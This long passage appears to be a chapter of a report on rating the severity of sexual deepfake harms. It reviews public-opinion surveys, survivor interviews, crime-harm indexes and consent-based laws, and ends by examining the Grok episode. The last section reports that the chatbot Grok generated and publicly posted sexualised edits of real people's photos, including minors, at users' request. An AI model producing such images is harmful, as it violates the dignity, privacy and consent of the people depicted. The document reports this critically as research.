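A clear label should remove much of the harm that deepfakes cause by deceiving people. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, tested such labels on a representative sample of American adults. Respondents thought non-sexual deepfakes were substantially less wrong when they were marked as fictional, but the label made no difference for pornographic ones. They still found those videos extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them.

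This is consistent with the view of philosophers who think the wrong lies in the lack of consent. It also gives a rater a reason not to lower the score just because the man in Case B added a watermark.

In a follow-up study, Kugler and Pace found that people judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading real intimate pictures, and slightly more blameworthy. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), a much larger survey, instead found more support for criminalizing acts involving real images than those involving deepfakes. YouGov asked 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023 whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from -2 ("definitely should not") to 2 ("definitely should"). Sharing real images without consent scored 0.27 higher than sharing deepfakes of ordinary people. Secretly filming or photographing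 someone scored 0.56 higher than making a deepfake, a difference of half a standard deviation.

The two results may be compatible. Someone can think a deepfake does as much harm as a real picture and still hesitate to make it a crime to create one privately. Kugler and Pace also asked about making and spreading deepfakes together, whereas Umbach and colleagues asked about each separately and found the larger gap for making. Only 28% of Umbach and colleagues' respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography before the survey, so many were judging something they had just read about.

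For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45 but collected no ratings. The women said that people blame and shame the victim even when they know the content is fake, so labelling a deepfake may not prevent the harm. One said that if a girl's deepfake goes viral, everyone assumes she is "bad", but if the victim is a boy, people tell each other to let it go. The paper also describes a 23-year-old student whose peers circulated manipulated sexual images of her. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies.

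Accounts from fifteen women with internet access aren't enough to establish how common this is, but they suggest that Case B, where the woman keeps her job and her place among her colleagues, describes a fairly tolerant office. For the same picture, a severity score based on consequences would be higher in Rajshahi than in Rotterdam, while a score based on the violation would be the same in both.

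### Making, sharing and looking

The survey closest to Case A is *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024). It asked 315 Americans on the survey site Prolific to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them, and to assume that they didn't know it existed. Each participant rated three of 18 scenarios, which varied by maker (a stranger or an intimate partner), content (the participant in a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and motive (entertainment, sexual pleasure or causing harm).

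In the median scenario, about 90% of respondents called making the video somewhat or totally unacceptable. About 94% said the same of sharing it, even in a private group chat, but only 53% objected to searching for one that someone else had made. The sexual scenario people minded least was a partner making the video for his or her own pleasure, which 82% still found unacceptable. By contrast, 32% objected to a partner making a video of them playing a sport for fun.

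One comparison separates objections to the lack of consent from objections to sexual content. Of the 154 people who read a sexual scenario involving a partner, 116 thought it totally acceptable for a couple to make real intimate images if both agreed, but none thought it totally acceptable for a partner to make a fake one without asking. Lack of consent was also the most common reason people gave for objecting. One wrote that "my body and how it looks belongs to me", which is close to Kirkpatrick's argument about having a say.

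A few respondents agreed with the sceptic. One had no problem with a partner's video "as long as it doesn't get shared", and another disliked the idea but said that nobody can stop a stranger fantasising. But overall, the answers suggest that most Americans would also object to the sealed deepfake in Öhman's dilemma. Öhman had no data on this question.

The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about severity. First, respondents who read about a secret video of themselves know about it, so they may be rating the shock of discovery, which Case A leaves out. Second, the survey measures acceptability, which can differ from severity: nearly everyone finds queue-jumping unacceptable but would rate it less severe than a broken leg.

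Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, surveyed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia in November 2024. Each participant saw one nude picture of a person who doesn't exist and had to imagine that somebody had made it by running a real person's social media photo through an undressing app. Participants rated the harm from making the image and the harm from sharing it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

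| Victim shown | Harm from making | Harm from sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Man | 4.04 | 4.07 |

The two columns are almost equal, but this is weaker support for a high score in Case A than it first appears, because the instructions also said that someone had posted the image on social media. Participants were therefore rating the first step of something like Case B, and they may have thought about the audience both times. The harm questions also had only moderate internal consistency as a scale. An earlier British experiment, summarised by Brigham and colleagues, compared sharing a deepfake with keeping it for private sexual gratification, and participants judged the private use less harmful.

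The ten-country survey found a similar order. Respondents were most lenient about viewing deepfakes, which scored 0.68 below sharing them. They judged paying someone to make a deepfake more harshly than making one, although the victim is in the same position either way. Umbach and colleagues suggest that people see the trouble and expense as a sign of malice. If so, the ratings measure blame as well as harm, and a severity scale based on them would include the perpetrator's motives along with the victim's injury.

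### Who rates, and whom they rate

Participants rated the harm to male victims only 0.13 to 0.15 points below the harm to female victims. This roughly supports Kirkpatrick's hunch that people would see a wrong even if the victim were a rich, straight man, although participants knew nothing about the men's wealth or sexuality. Oppression of women can explain some of the perceived harm, but apparently not most of it.

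The rater's own sex made a bigger difference. Men rated the harm of making the image at 3.98 and women at 4.23. The Delphi panel was 68% men. If its men and women differed by the same amount, its average rating of dignitary harms would be less than 0.05 of a point lower than an evenly split panel's.

Americans saw less harm than Britons and Australians, and they blamed victims more. They rated the harm of making the image at 3.78 when the woman in it was Black, 4.05 when she was East Asian and 4.11 when she was white. Eaton and colleagues had predicted the lower rating for Black women, based on racist stereotypes about their sexuality. British and Australian participants didn't show this gap, though some may have guessed the experiment's purpose and answered more carefully.

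That finding is a concern for calibrating severity scales on public opinion. A scale based on uncorrected American ratings would score the same violation lower if the victim were Black.

The fame of the person depicted seems to have a limited effect on how harmful people think a deepfake is. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the men in the British experiment thought deepfakes of celebrities were less harmful than deepfakes of other people, while the women made no distinction. In the ten-country survey, the difference between celebrities and ordinary people was 0.03 on a five-point scale, too small to be meaningful.

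### Sexual harm next to fraud and violence

A rating of 4 out of 5 can't show how a deepfake compares with a stolen pension unless the same people rate the pension. A British survey gets part of the way there. In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), Sippy, Enock and colleagues questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,403 adults between May 31 and June 5 of that year, and 90.4% were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes. The researchers then asked about particular consequences:

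| Consequence of deepfakes | Somewhat or very concerned |
| --- | --- |
| More child sexual abuse material | 94.3% |
| Distrust of information | 92.1% |
| Manipulated public opinion | 91.8% |
| Misogyny and online violence against women and girls | 89.6% |
| Fraud | 89.4% |
| Support for extremist narratives | 89.1% |
| Effects on elections | 87.4% |

The same percentage of respondents are concerned about violence against women as about fraud, but the percentages for all the harms listed are within seven points of each other. Nearly everyone is concerned about every harm, so the percentages can't rank the harms by seriousness.

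Respondents differed much more on the survey's questions about personal fear. About 61% feared becoming a target of deepfake fraud, 50% feared a fake that showed them saying something offensive or otherwise harmed them, and 26% feared deepfake pornography. Fear depends on how likely people think something is, so these figures don't prove that the public cares more about money, as a defender of current scales could claim. The average respondent was 46, and a retired man may find sexual deepfakes appalling and still not expect anyone to make one of him. Women were far more likely than men to fear deepfake pornography.

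Opinion polls on regulation have the same limitation. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* reports that 81% of Americans polled agreed that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes just as they would copyrighted music. This shows support for applying the same takedown rule to a person's likeness and a record company's property, but doesn't show which loss people think is worse.

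#### Willingness to fine

The best attempt at a common scale comes from research on content moderation. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), a study funded by Facebook, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, about 200 in each. Each person read about 33 of 66 kinds of harmful post, including "revenge porn". For each one, respondents named the fine they would impose on the poster and the amount Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately, and they could enter any number, including zero. The severity of a type of content is the average of the two answers.

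The open-ended numbers separated the harms much more than an ordinary rating scale did. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, Americans gave child exploitation imagery 4.68 and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of less than 2. In money, the ratio was almost 15. When the researchers ranked the 66 types from least to most severe, the sums grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 24 places in the American data. A scale that stops at 5 gives the worst harms similar scores near the top. This could also be happening in the three-nation experiment, where most averages are near 4, leaving little room above them.

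Because currencies and people's ideas of a large fine vary, the researchers rescaled each respondent's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. Someone whose fines ranged from $1 to $50 therefore counts the same as someone whose fines ran into the millions. The rescaled sums can be used to compare types of content with one another, but not as actual amounts of money.

They sorted the 66 types into nine topics and published the median rank of each, where 1 is the most severe. These are seven of the nine, with the United States and Egypt as contrasting countries:

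| Topic | All countries | United States | Egypt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable groups, such as children | 10 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| Financial harm | 15.5 | 15.5 | 22 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 23 | 27 | 15 |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Violence | 31 | 23 | 43 |
| Sexual content | 36 | 32 | 21.5 |
| Spam and platform abuse | 60.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 |

Financial harm outranked violence in all eight countries and sexual content in every country except Egypt. Sexual content outranked violence in five of the eight. Taken at face value, these rankings count against the view that expert scales give too much weight to money, because ordinary users seem to agree with the scales.

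The categories make that reading unreliable. Sexual content includes sexual activity and explicit language, which may not violate anyone's consent, and respondents who aren't bothered by ordinary pornography lower the median. Financial harm includes privacy violations, which are a dignitary harm, as well as fraud. Respondents were also rating posts rather than the acts shown in them. A photograph of a mutilated body counts as violent content, but looking at it isn't like being attacked, whereas a scam post can cost the reader her savings.

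Americans and Brazilians ranked non-consensual intimate images of adults as less severe than people elsewhere did, and Egyptians ranked them as more severe. No two countries had the same ranking, though the correlations between their rankings ranged from about 0.63 to 0.89. A worldwide severity scale has to settle these disagreements, and averaging mostly favours the views of whichever countries researchers surveyed.

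#### A framework from moderators and users

*A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) is a qualitative companion study by four researchers from the same university. Over ten months, 52 people sorted cards and gave interviews. Forty were experts in fields such as content policy and mental health, and the rest were ordinary social media users. The resulting framework has four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that make a harm more or less severe, including intent, agency, scale and vulnerability.

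The framework counts emotional and relational harm as well as physical and financial harm, so Case B fits easily. Case A doesn't, because the woman's body, feelings, relationships and finances are all unaffected. A moderator could note the man's intent and her lack of agency, but the framework treats those as factors that make an existing harm worse.

### What crime-harm indexes charge for a sexual offence

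Criminologists have a similar problem, because a simple count of crimes treats a rape and a stolen bicycle equally. Crime-harm indexes instead weight offences by severity, and there are two main ways to choose the weights.

One way to measure severity is to use prison sentences. In 2016 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and two colleagues proposed the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights each offence by the starting sentence, in days, that English sentencing guidelines set for a first offender. Murder scores 5,475 days, rape 1,825 and grievous bodily harm with intent 1,460. The five-year starting point for rape applies where the court finds no severe physical or psychological harm, so the index ranks a rape that leaves no injury above a deliberate attack that leaves a serious injury.

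A second approach is to estimate what victims lose. In 2018, economists at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, put a price on the physical and emotional harm of crime by multiplying four things: the chance that a crime causes a given injury or emotional effect, the share of a person's quality of life it takes away, how long it lasts, and the value of a year in full health (£70,000). They then added costs such as lost work, medical care and policing. The estimated average cost was about £3.2 million for a homicide, £39,360 for a rape, £14,050 for violence with injury, £6,520 for other sexual offences, £5,930 for a domestic burglary and £1,290 for a fraud.

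The sentencing index and the Home Office cost estimates both rank rape above most violence, and the Home Office puts the cost of even the lesser sexual offences at about five times that of the average fraud. Facebook users, by contrast, rank financial harm above sexual content. One murder equals three rapes on the sentencing index, but one homicide equals about 82 rapes in the Home Office figures.

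The gap arises because a criminal sentence reflects what the offender did as well as what the victim lost. Scheuerman and colleagues make a related point about the degrees of murder in American law, where planning makes the crime worse although the victim dies either way. A quality-of-life estimate leaves out the offender's conduct. The Home Office method would assign almost no cost to Gardner and Shute's pure case, in which the unconscious victim never learns of the rape.

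The same arithmetic can put a monetary value on the harm from a deepfake. Suppose the distress in Case B reduces the woman's quality of life by a tenth for six months. The loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × £70,000, or £3,500, which would be level 1 in the financial column of the Delphi rubric. Case A has a loss of zero, however many women it involves. The sentencing index can give Case A a positive weight, but only where it is a crime, and the weight then depends on how serious legislators think it is. The index therefore can't show whether the law treats these harms seriously enough.

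### What ratings can settle

Survey ratings are the right evidence for one question, how the public weighs different harms against each other. If most people would fine the maker of a sexual deepfake as much as a burglar, a scale that puts the two three levels apart doesn't reflect the public's priorities, and its builders should at least explain why. A ministry that spends public money has some duty to consider those priorities.

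Ratings can't show that the public is right. English courts did not treat rape within marriage as a crime until 1991, and for much of the time before that, husbands, and perhaps wives, might have agreed with them if surveyed. Jiang and colleagues warn against using their own results as the gold standard for policy. They point out that people may not recognize a harm they have never encountered. Someone who knows nothing about anorexia, for example, might see only a thin person in a picture that promotes it. The low American ranking of eating disorder content surprised them for this reason.

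Experts have blind spots too, and their scales differ from lay ratings most clearly when there is a single victim. Participants in the three-nation experiment judged a deepfake of one person very harmful. The Delphi rubric's levels depend on headcounts, so the same deepfake can score no higher than a 1 or 2 for human rights and privacy. The scores aren't comparable, since a 4 from the public means "very harmful to this person" and a 4 in the rubric means something like mass casualties. But respondents gave high ratings without being told that many other people were affected.

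The two groups seem to view financial harm similarly. British adults fear fraudulent deepfakes more than any other kind, and Facebook users ranked financial harm second of nine topics. If members of the public had written the rubric, they might well have given financial harm just as much weight.

Public ratings would be most useful for Case C, with its million victims, but they are missing. The studies that asked people to rate deepfakes one by one had them judge an act or a single victim, and didn't vary the number of victims. So we don't know whether people think a million secret deepfakes are worse than a death, or refuse the comparison as Scanlon would. A fairly cheap experiment could answer this. Researchers could describe Case B with one, a thousand or a million victims, list it with a broken leg, a $10,000 theft and a death, and let people rate each with any number they liked.

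## Survivors' accounts and consent-based law

Most people who answered those surveys had to imagine finding a sexual image of themselves online. Researchers have also interviewed people who have had this experience. They mention injuries that someone designing a severity scale might not think of, such as having to prove that a naked picture of yourself is fake. Many of the campaigners and researchers who work with them want the law to depend on whether the person consented, regardless of any suffering afterwards.

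### What survivors describe

The largest set of interviews mostly concerns real images. For *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand between November 2017 and July 2018. Someone had made or shared sexual images of each participant without consent, or threatened to share them. The team recruited through Facebook advertisements, Twitter, word of mouth and a few support organisations. Of the participants, 67 were women and 51 were under 30. Only a very small number had found altered pictures of themselves.

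Many participants described a break that divided their lives into before and after, which McGlynn and colleagues call "social rupture". One woman, Anna, changed her hair colour and put on weight so that people who had seen the videos wouldn't recognise her. Most participants said the harm had no end, because the images could resurface at any time. Some cut themselves off from their friends or the internet. Others became wary of men in public, and one began dressing her daughters in extra layers.

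Another participant, Louise, had received only threats. She still didn't know whether the sender would carry them out, and she took an overdose. McGlynn and colleagues found more generally that the type of abuse didn't determine how bad the harm was. A scale that counts viewers would rank a threat that nobody carried out below a fake that reaches 200 colleagues, as in Case B, which would be the wrong order for Louise.

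An overdose and the post-traumatic stress that doctors diagnosed in some participants are both material consequences. The interviews are therefore good evidence that intimate image abuse can cause injuries that should count even on a scale of purely material harms. They are weaker evidence about Case B, where the woman has no diagnosis and keeps her job.

The most relevant interviews about sexualised deepfakes come from Australia, where Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in June 2024 for *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026). The victims described much the same anxiety, shame and fear for their careers as people whose real pictures had circulated. They also felt they had to prove the images were fake. Stella's ex-partner sent her the pictures, insisted that they showed her and said nobody else would know the difference. Taylor had to correct a manager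 who had followed a fake OnlyFans page in her name and thought it was a side job. Rini and Cohen used the story about Lyndon Johnson's rumour to illustrate this kind of injury.

Some of the same victims played down the harm, according to Flynn, Powell and colleagues' *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), an earlier article on these interviews. Ashanti pointed out that nobody had harmed her physically. Another woman hadn't thought her case serious enough to report. Three victims went to the police, who took no action. Officers told one to delete the photo and advised another to change her phone number.

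Flynn and colleagues suggest that playing the harm down may have been a way of coping. Ashanti did play it down, but she also described anxiety, a loss of self-worth and damage to her family relationships. Her account makes it harder to object that the researchers believe victims who call the abuse devastating and explain away those who call it minor. She was probably comparing her injury with a beating, not denying that she had one. Many severity scales invite the same comparison because their clearest levels describe physical injuries.

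### Who comes forward

Interviews can't show how common these experiences are. An advertisement about abuse will mostly attract people who think of what happened to them as abuse and who still care about it. McGlynn and colleagues suspect that more women than men took part partly because women suffer more. Flynn and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, since the worst affected may not want to discuss their experiences with a stranger. A recruitment company found their participants by writing to people on its research database, which probably made it less likely that only the worst affected replied.

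According to *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), 22.6% of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries had experienced some form of this abuse, and 30.9% of the victims had told nobody. It's unlikely that a fifth of adults have gone through what Anna did. Rackley, Gavey, McGlynn and colleagues acknowledge that the abuse may have little impact on some people's lives. A scale that gave every case the score Anna's deserves would overstate the harm to many victims, and one that relied on formal complaints would miss a large share of them.

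No victim's account covers Case A, because people can't describe an image they don't know about. The closest account comes from a perpetrator, who said that up to 20 members of an online group had edited and shared pictures from a woman's OnlyFans account. He said they didn't think about her perspective because they assumed she would never find out. His account differs from Case A because the group shared the pictures. All ten perpetrators had shared images as well as making them.

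### Choosing a category on a reporting form

Survivors who ask a platform to remove an image usually have to pick a type of harm from a list. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people in the United States about this process. Someone had stolen one participant's erotic photos, impersonated them on Instagram and set up a website to solicit sex from their followers. The participant could report impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content, but not all three, and searched online for the option most likely to work. Participants believed that platforms took a report of one violation more seriously than a report of several. The Delphi rubric has a similar weakness because it scores a risk only by its worst column.

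Another participant was hurt more by who saw her photos than by the photos themselves. An impersonator had used pictures of her in leggings and shorts on an account aimed at Muslims. She was comfortable with the photos being seen by people who were used to women dressing that way, but ashamed when others saw them, a harm that a category for nudity would not cover.

Reporting could also repeat the violation. To get stolen nude photos taken down, one participant had to find them on a website and submit screenshots. The participant did this five more times when reports failed or the photos reappeared. A 2026 review of seven platforms by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found that the dominant ones keep a reported image visible while they check the report. Fontana and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright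 complaints quickly got images removed.

Qiwei and colleagues interviewed only people who had at least begun a report, so they may have missed the most discouraged people. Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026) describes a report on 13 survivors, all of whom had met barriers to justice. If part of the harm depends on how platforms and police respond, a rater who scores an incident on its first day may have to revise the score a month later.

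### The argument for a consent test

McGlynn and colleagues distinguish the wrong of making or sharing the image without consent from any harm that follows. They argue that the wrong breaches a person's rights to dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy even if nothing else happens. If the crime also required harm, prosecutors would have to prove it with evidence from the victim, and courts might expect victims to react in a particular way. For example, if a woman calmly went back to work the next day, that could help the defence of the man who abused her.

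A test of motive creates a similar problem. The Australian perpetrators who said they wanted to cause harm were mostly angry with a former partner. Others said they were curious about the software or wanted to make their friends laugh, and one had fake images of his friends printed on T-shirts. A law that requires intent to humiliate might miss some of these men, although the pictures could be just as degrading.

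Many campaigners therefore favour consent-based offences, which a prosecutor can prove without showing a motive or any resulting harm. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, a January 2026 article by the Oxford researcher Fedorczyk, similarly defines sexual deepfakes by the lack of consent and the deliberate sexualisation of someone's body.

There is less agreement about names. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that activists reject "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent. Many researchers prefer "image-based sexual abuse", but that name groups a picture with physical assault, and victims like Ashanti hesitate over the comparison. Stella told Flynn and colleagues that she didn't feel like a victim because she had come to see herself as partly responsible. Qiwei and colleagues left "survivor" out of their advertisements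 so that participants could choose their own label. The name also matters for severity, because a rater will probably score a fake higher under "sexual abuse" than under "inappropriate content".

Views on prison also differ. Clare McGlynn and Nicole Westmarland interviewed 20 survivors of sexual violence for a 2019 article, and many wanted recognition and a meaningful consequence for the offender, though not necessarily prison. Some of the people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed cared most about getting the images removed. Flynn and colleagues want governments to consider criminalising the making and possession of sexual deepfakes, for the message this would send, but they also want rules for the apps and their advertising. Many offenders are young, which complicates the argument for long sentences. Most of the suspects South Korean police caught over sexual deepfakes in 2024 were teenagers.

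### What a prosecutor has to prove

Legislators have accepted the argument for a consent test to very different degrees. The table gives the main elements for images of adults. The answers for Cases A and B are predictions that assume the fake is realistic and explicit.

| Law | What the prosecutor must prove | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | He intentionally made an intimate image of her, or asked for one, without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consented | Yes | Yes, and sharing it is a separate crime |
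| EU Directive 2024/1385 | He made or altered a sexually explicit image and made it accessible to the public without her consent, in a way likely to cause her serious harm | No | Probably |
| US Take It Down Act | He knowingly published a realistic fake online without her consent, and either meant to cause harm or caused it | No | Probably |
| South Korea, sexual crimes act | He made a sexual fake against her will, or possessed, bought, saved or watched one | Yes | Yes, and perhaps some of the colleagues too |

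#### England and Wales

The English offence comes closest to what campaigners asked for. A 2024 proposal would have required proof that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, but the 2025 Act has no such requirement. The man in Case A commits the crime when he makes the picture, although the police can't do much until somebody finds it. According to Fedorczyk, the government's announcement that it would bring the offence into force came only after Grok's sexual images caused an outcry.

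Only magistrates' courts can try the offence, according to a comparison for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026). Because these courts can impose only short sentences, the law criminalises the violation but limits how severely a judge can punish it.

#### The European Union

The EU directive requires that the conduct be likely to cause serious harm. A prosecutor would need to show that sending such a picture to 200 colleagues could be expected to seriously harm the woman in Case B, but not that it did. She might still have to describe her distress, because it would be the most obvious evidence. The directive's provision on fakes refers to images that appear to show sexually explicit activities, so an ordinary fake nude might fall outside it.

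The directive doesn't cover making a fake without publishing it, so it doesn't cover Case A. The EU's ban on nudification systems applies to the tools, not to the people who use them. Member states have until June 2027 to comply with the directive and can go further than it requires. Bailie reports that the Netherlands already punishes people who make or possess a sexual image of someone without that person's knowledge or consent.

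#### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, counts psychological, financial and reputational harm, so the woman's distress in Case B would probably be enough. If she had laughed it off and her colleagues had thought no less of her, a prosecutor would have to prove that the man meant to harm her, and he could say it was a joke. McGlynn and colleagues object to this kind of dependence on the victim's reaction. For images of minors, Congress required a motive, such as humiliation or sexual gratification, but not proof of harm.

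Many states have their own laws, and Ding and colleagues note that several of these criminalise creating intimate images without making clear who counts as the creator. In Case A, the creator could be either the man or the company behind the app.

#### South Korea

South Korea used to punish people for making sexual deepfakes only if they intended to distribute them. Amendments in 2024 removed that condition, and *My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes how they also banned owning, buying and viewing synthetic sexual material made without consent. The maximum sentences are seven years for making a fake and three for possessing or watching one, according to Bailie. A colleague in Case B who deliberately saved the picture could therefore face prosecution.

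Even here, consent isn't the only element, because the image must also be of a kind that could arouse sexual desire or shame. That requires a judgment about the image, but not about how much the woman suffered.

### Free expression

The best-known legal challenge is to Minnesota's nudification law, HF 1606, which targets services that undress people in photographs. The governor signed it on May 7, 2026, and it was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued in late July. Judge Donovan Frank denied the company a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction to block the law, and gave a lot of weight to xAI's delay, according to Mike Masnick (2026) in *Nudification stories* on the technology blog Techdirt. As of September 9, Frank hadn't ruled on whether the law violates free speech.

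Masnick dislikes xAI but thinks the law is badly drafted. Its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and the law applies even if the person in the picture consented. He quotes the commentator Kathryn Tewson, who says Grok would break the law if it edited her own photograph, at her request, to show her in a bikini. xAI adds that the law covers shirtless men, medical illustrations, political parody and images that nobody shares.

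These objections to HF 1606 are serious, but they mostly don't apply to a consent test, since one of them is that the law lacks such a test. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court upheld an earlier law against sharing intimate images, partly because it covered only intentional sharing without consent, exempted things like journalism, and was limited to private matters.

A consent test alone wouldn't protect satire, because few politicians would agree to a cruel cartoon of themselves, so laws need other limits. The English creation offence covers only images that look like photographs or film, and the Take It Down Act excludes matters of public concern. Case A remains the most doubtful under American law. xAI's complaint about images that nobody shares would apply to it directly, and a court would have to decide whether making a picture for oneself is expression that the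 state can punish.

### Private fantasy

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't punish a man merely for possessing obscene films at home. Someone could argue from this ruling that criminalizing Case A punishes a man for his fantasies only because he used software to have them. The pervert's dilemma is the philosophical version of this objection.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it leaves a person's thoughts alone and forbids making a realistic sexual image of a real person. They can also say that private images tend to reach other people. All ten perpetrators in the Australian study had shared theirs, but ten volunteers can't show how many men keep such images to themselves. Consent-based arguments also don't address a ban's effect on privacy. The police can rarely discover a private image without searching someone's phone or laptop, and a crime that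 covers private files gives them more reasons to search.

The objection is stronger against South Korea's ban on watching, because a viewer makes nothing and may not know the woman. Survey respondents were also much more lenient about viewing deepfakes than about making or sharing them. But demand from viewers gives people a reason to make the fakes. This supports the ban as prevention, but it doesn't show that each viewer seriously wrongs the woman.

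### If consent alone decides, can anyone rank cases?

If the only test is whether the person consented, a fake of a woman that a man deletes after a minute counts the same as a fake video of her being raped that he sends to her children.

Criminal law separates guilt from the severity of punishment. Under England's law on sharing intimate images, sharing without consent is enough for the basic crime, and the maximum sentence rises if the offender wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. Australian federal law allows up to six years in prison for transmitting a sexual deepfake and seven if the offender also made or altered it. The Dutch maximum is one year for making or possessing the image and two for distributing it.

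These maximums also show that lack of consent does little to determine severity. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent carries up to one year in prison in the Netherlands and up to seven in South Korea. Lawmakers had to choose those limits on other grounds, as Gardner and Shute would expect, since an unwanted handshake also lacks consent.

Separating guilt from punishment doesn't entirely free victims from having to show trauma. Judges often consider the effect on the victim when sentencing, so the offender may still get a lighter sentence if the victim is calm. But she doesn't risk an acquittal by coping well, and she can decide how much to tell the court.

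### A consent rule in a severity scale

A severity scale could work similarly, using the kind of floor discussed earlier. A sexual image made or shared without consent would start at the floor, and consequences could only raise its score.

Case A now scores 1 or 2 on the Delphi rubric, depending on the rater. With a floor of 2, it would always score 2. The scores for Cases B and C wouldn't change, so the floor would affect scores less than its supporters might hope.

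It would have a bigger effect on what raters need to know. They could score Case A without waiting for the woman to find out, and could score it above the bottom level even if the report left out her feelings. They would need to know whether she had consented, which is often obvious from the circumstances. When it isn't, they could also ask, as the English test does, whether the maker had any reasonable grounds to think she had.

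Survivors' accounts suggest factors that could rank cases above a severity floor without requiring a diagnosis: whether copies are still circulating, whether someone is threatening to share more, whether the victim has to persuade people that the image is fake, and how many times she has had to report it. A rater can check most of these from messages and platform records. The severity table in the Delphi study includes none of them for cases with only one victim.

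The rule also depends on what counts as a sexual image. People appear in other people's photographs without consent every day, so consent can't be the only condition. Laws usually define intimacy by parts of the body, and Minnesota's includes the inner thigh. A list of body parts would still leave out the case of the participant whose impersonator showed her in leggings to a Muslim audience, and that of Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who complained that Grok removed her hijab. Raters could instead judge whether the person herself would regard the picture as exposing her. That would cover both women, but raters would again have to find out how the victim feels.

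## Grok and other deployed systems

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, an AI system made sexual pictures of real people on a scale close to Case C, in which a million people suffer a dignitary harm and nobody loses a job or falls ill. The episode differed from Case C in that some victims missed work and some were children, but it forced companies, governments and the people who run incident databases to decide how bad such a harm is.

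### What Grok did

xAI's chatbot Grok works inside the social network X, where anyone can tag it in a reply and it answers in public. In December 2025 xAI began letting users edit pictures this way. People replied to strangers' photos with requests like "Put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results in the same threads, according to press reports collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329*. One target was Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, who had posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve.

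Fontana and colleagues point out that making and posting a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: find a tool, get a picture of the target, make the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. Grok combined these steps, so making the fake also published it. Case A, in which the man shows the picture to nobody, hardly arises here. The victim could easily find out, because the fake might appear under her own post.

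One of the first women targeted described her experience in the Catholic Herald's *Deepfake pornography and my experience of digital violation* (2026). "It did not matter that the image was fake," she wrote, and she found the feeling of exposure hard to explain to anyone who hadn't felt it. Her article mentions no illness, lost job or expense, so it is a rare first-hand account of something close to Case B.

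On January 7, a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, and later that day a user had Grok generate an image of her in a bikini. The AI Incident Database also filed this as a separate incident and listed both Good and her family as harmed. Because Good was already dead, a severity framework's column for psychological harm could cover only what her family felt.

### How many images

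Four attempts to count the images gave very different results. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in Grok's public photo tab early in the episode, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. Bloomberg reported an outside analysis that found thousands an hour. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a total of about 3 million, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Fontana and colleagues made the fourth count after xAI had restricted the tool.

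| Who counted | Result | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyleaks | About 1 a minute | Watched Grok's public photo tab for a short time |
| Analysis reported by Bloomberg | Thousands an hour | Counted over one day in early January |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | About 3 million from December 29 to January 9, of which 23,000 probably showed minors | Extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images |
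| Fontana and colleagues | 1,526 of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | Model screening and human checks, February 19 to March 27 |

Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute, which is the highest rate and about 190 times the lowest. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and a short look at one tab would miss most of the output.

The 3 million figure may also be too high because the campaign group counted any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear and didn't examine what users had asked for. Its total therefore includes pictures of invented people and probably some users' edits of their own photos. The OECD's AI-written summary describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

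None of the counts measures how many people the images showed, so a rater using the Delphi rubric's headcounts would have to guess whether 3 million images depicted 3 million victims or 100,000.

### The study of requests on X

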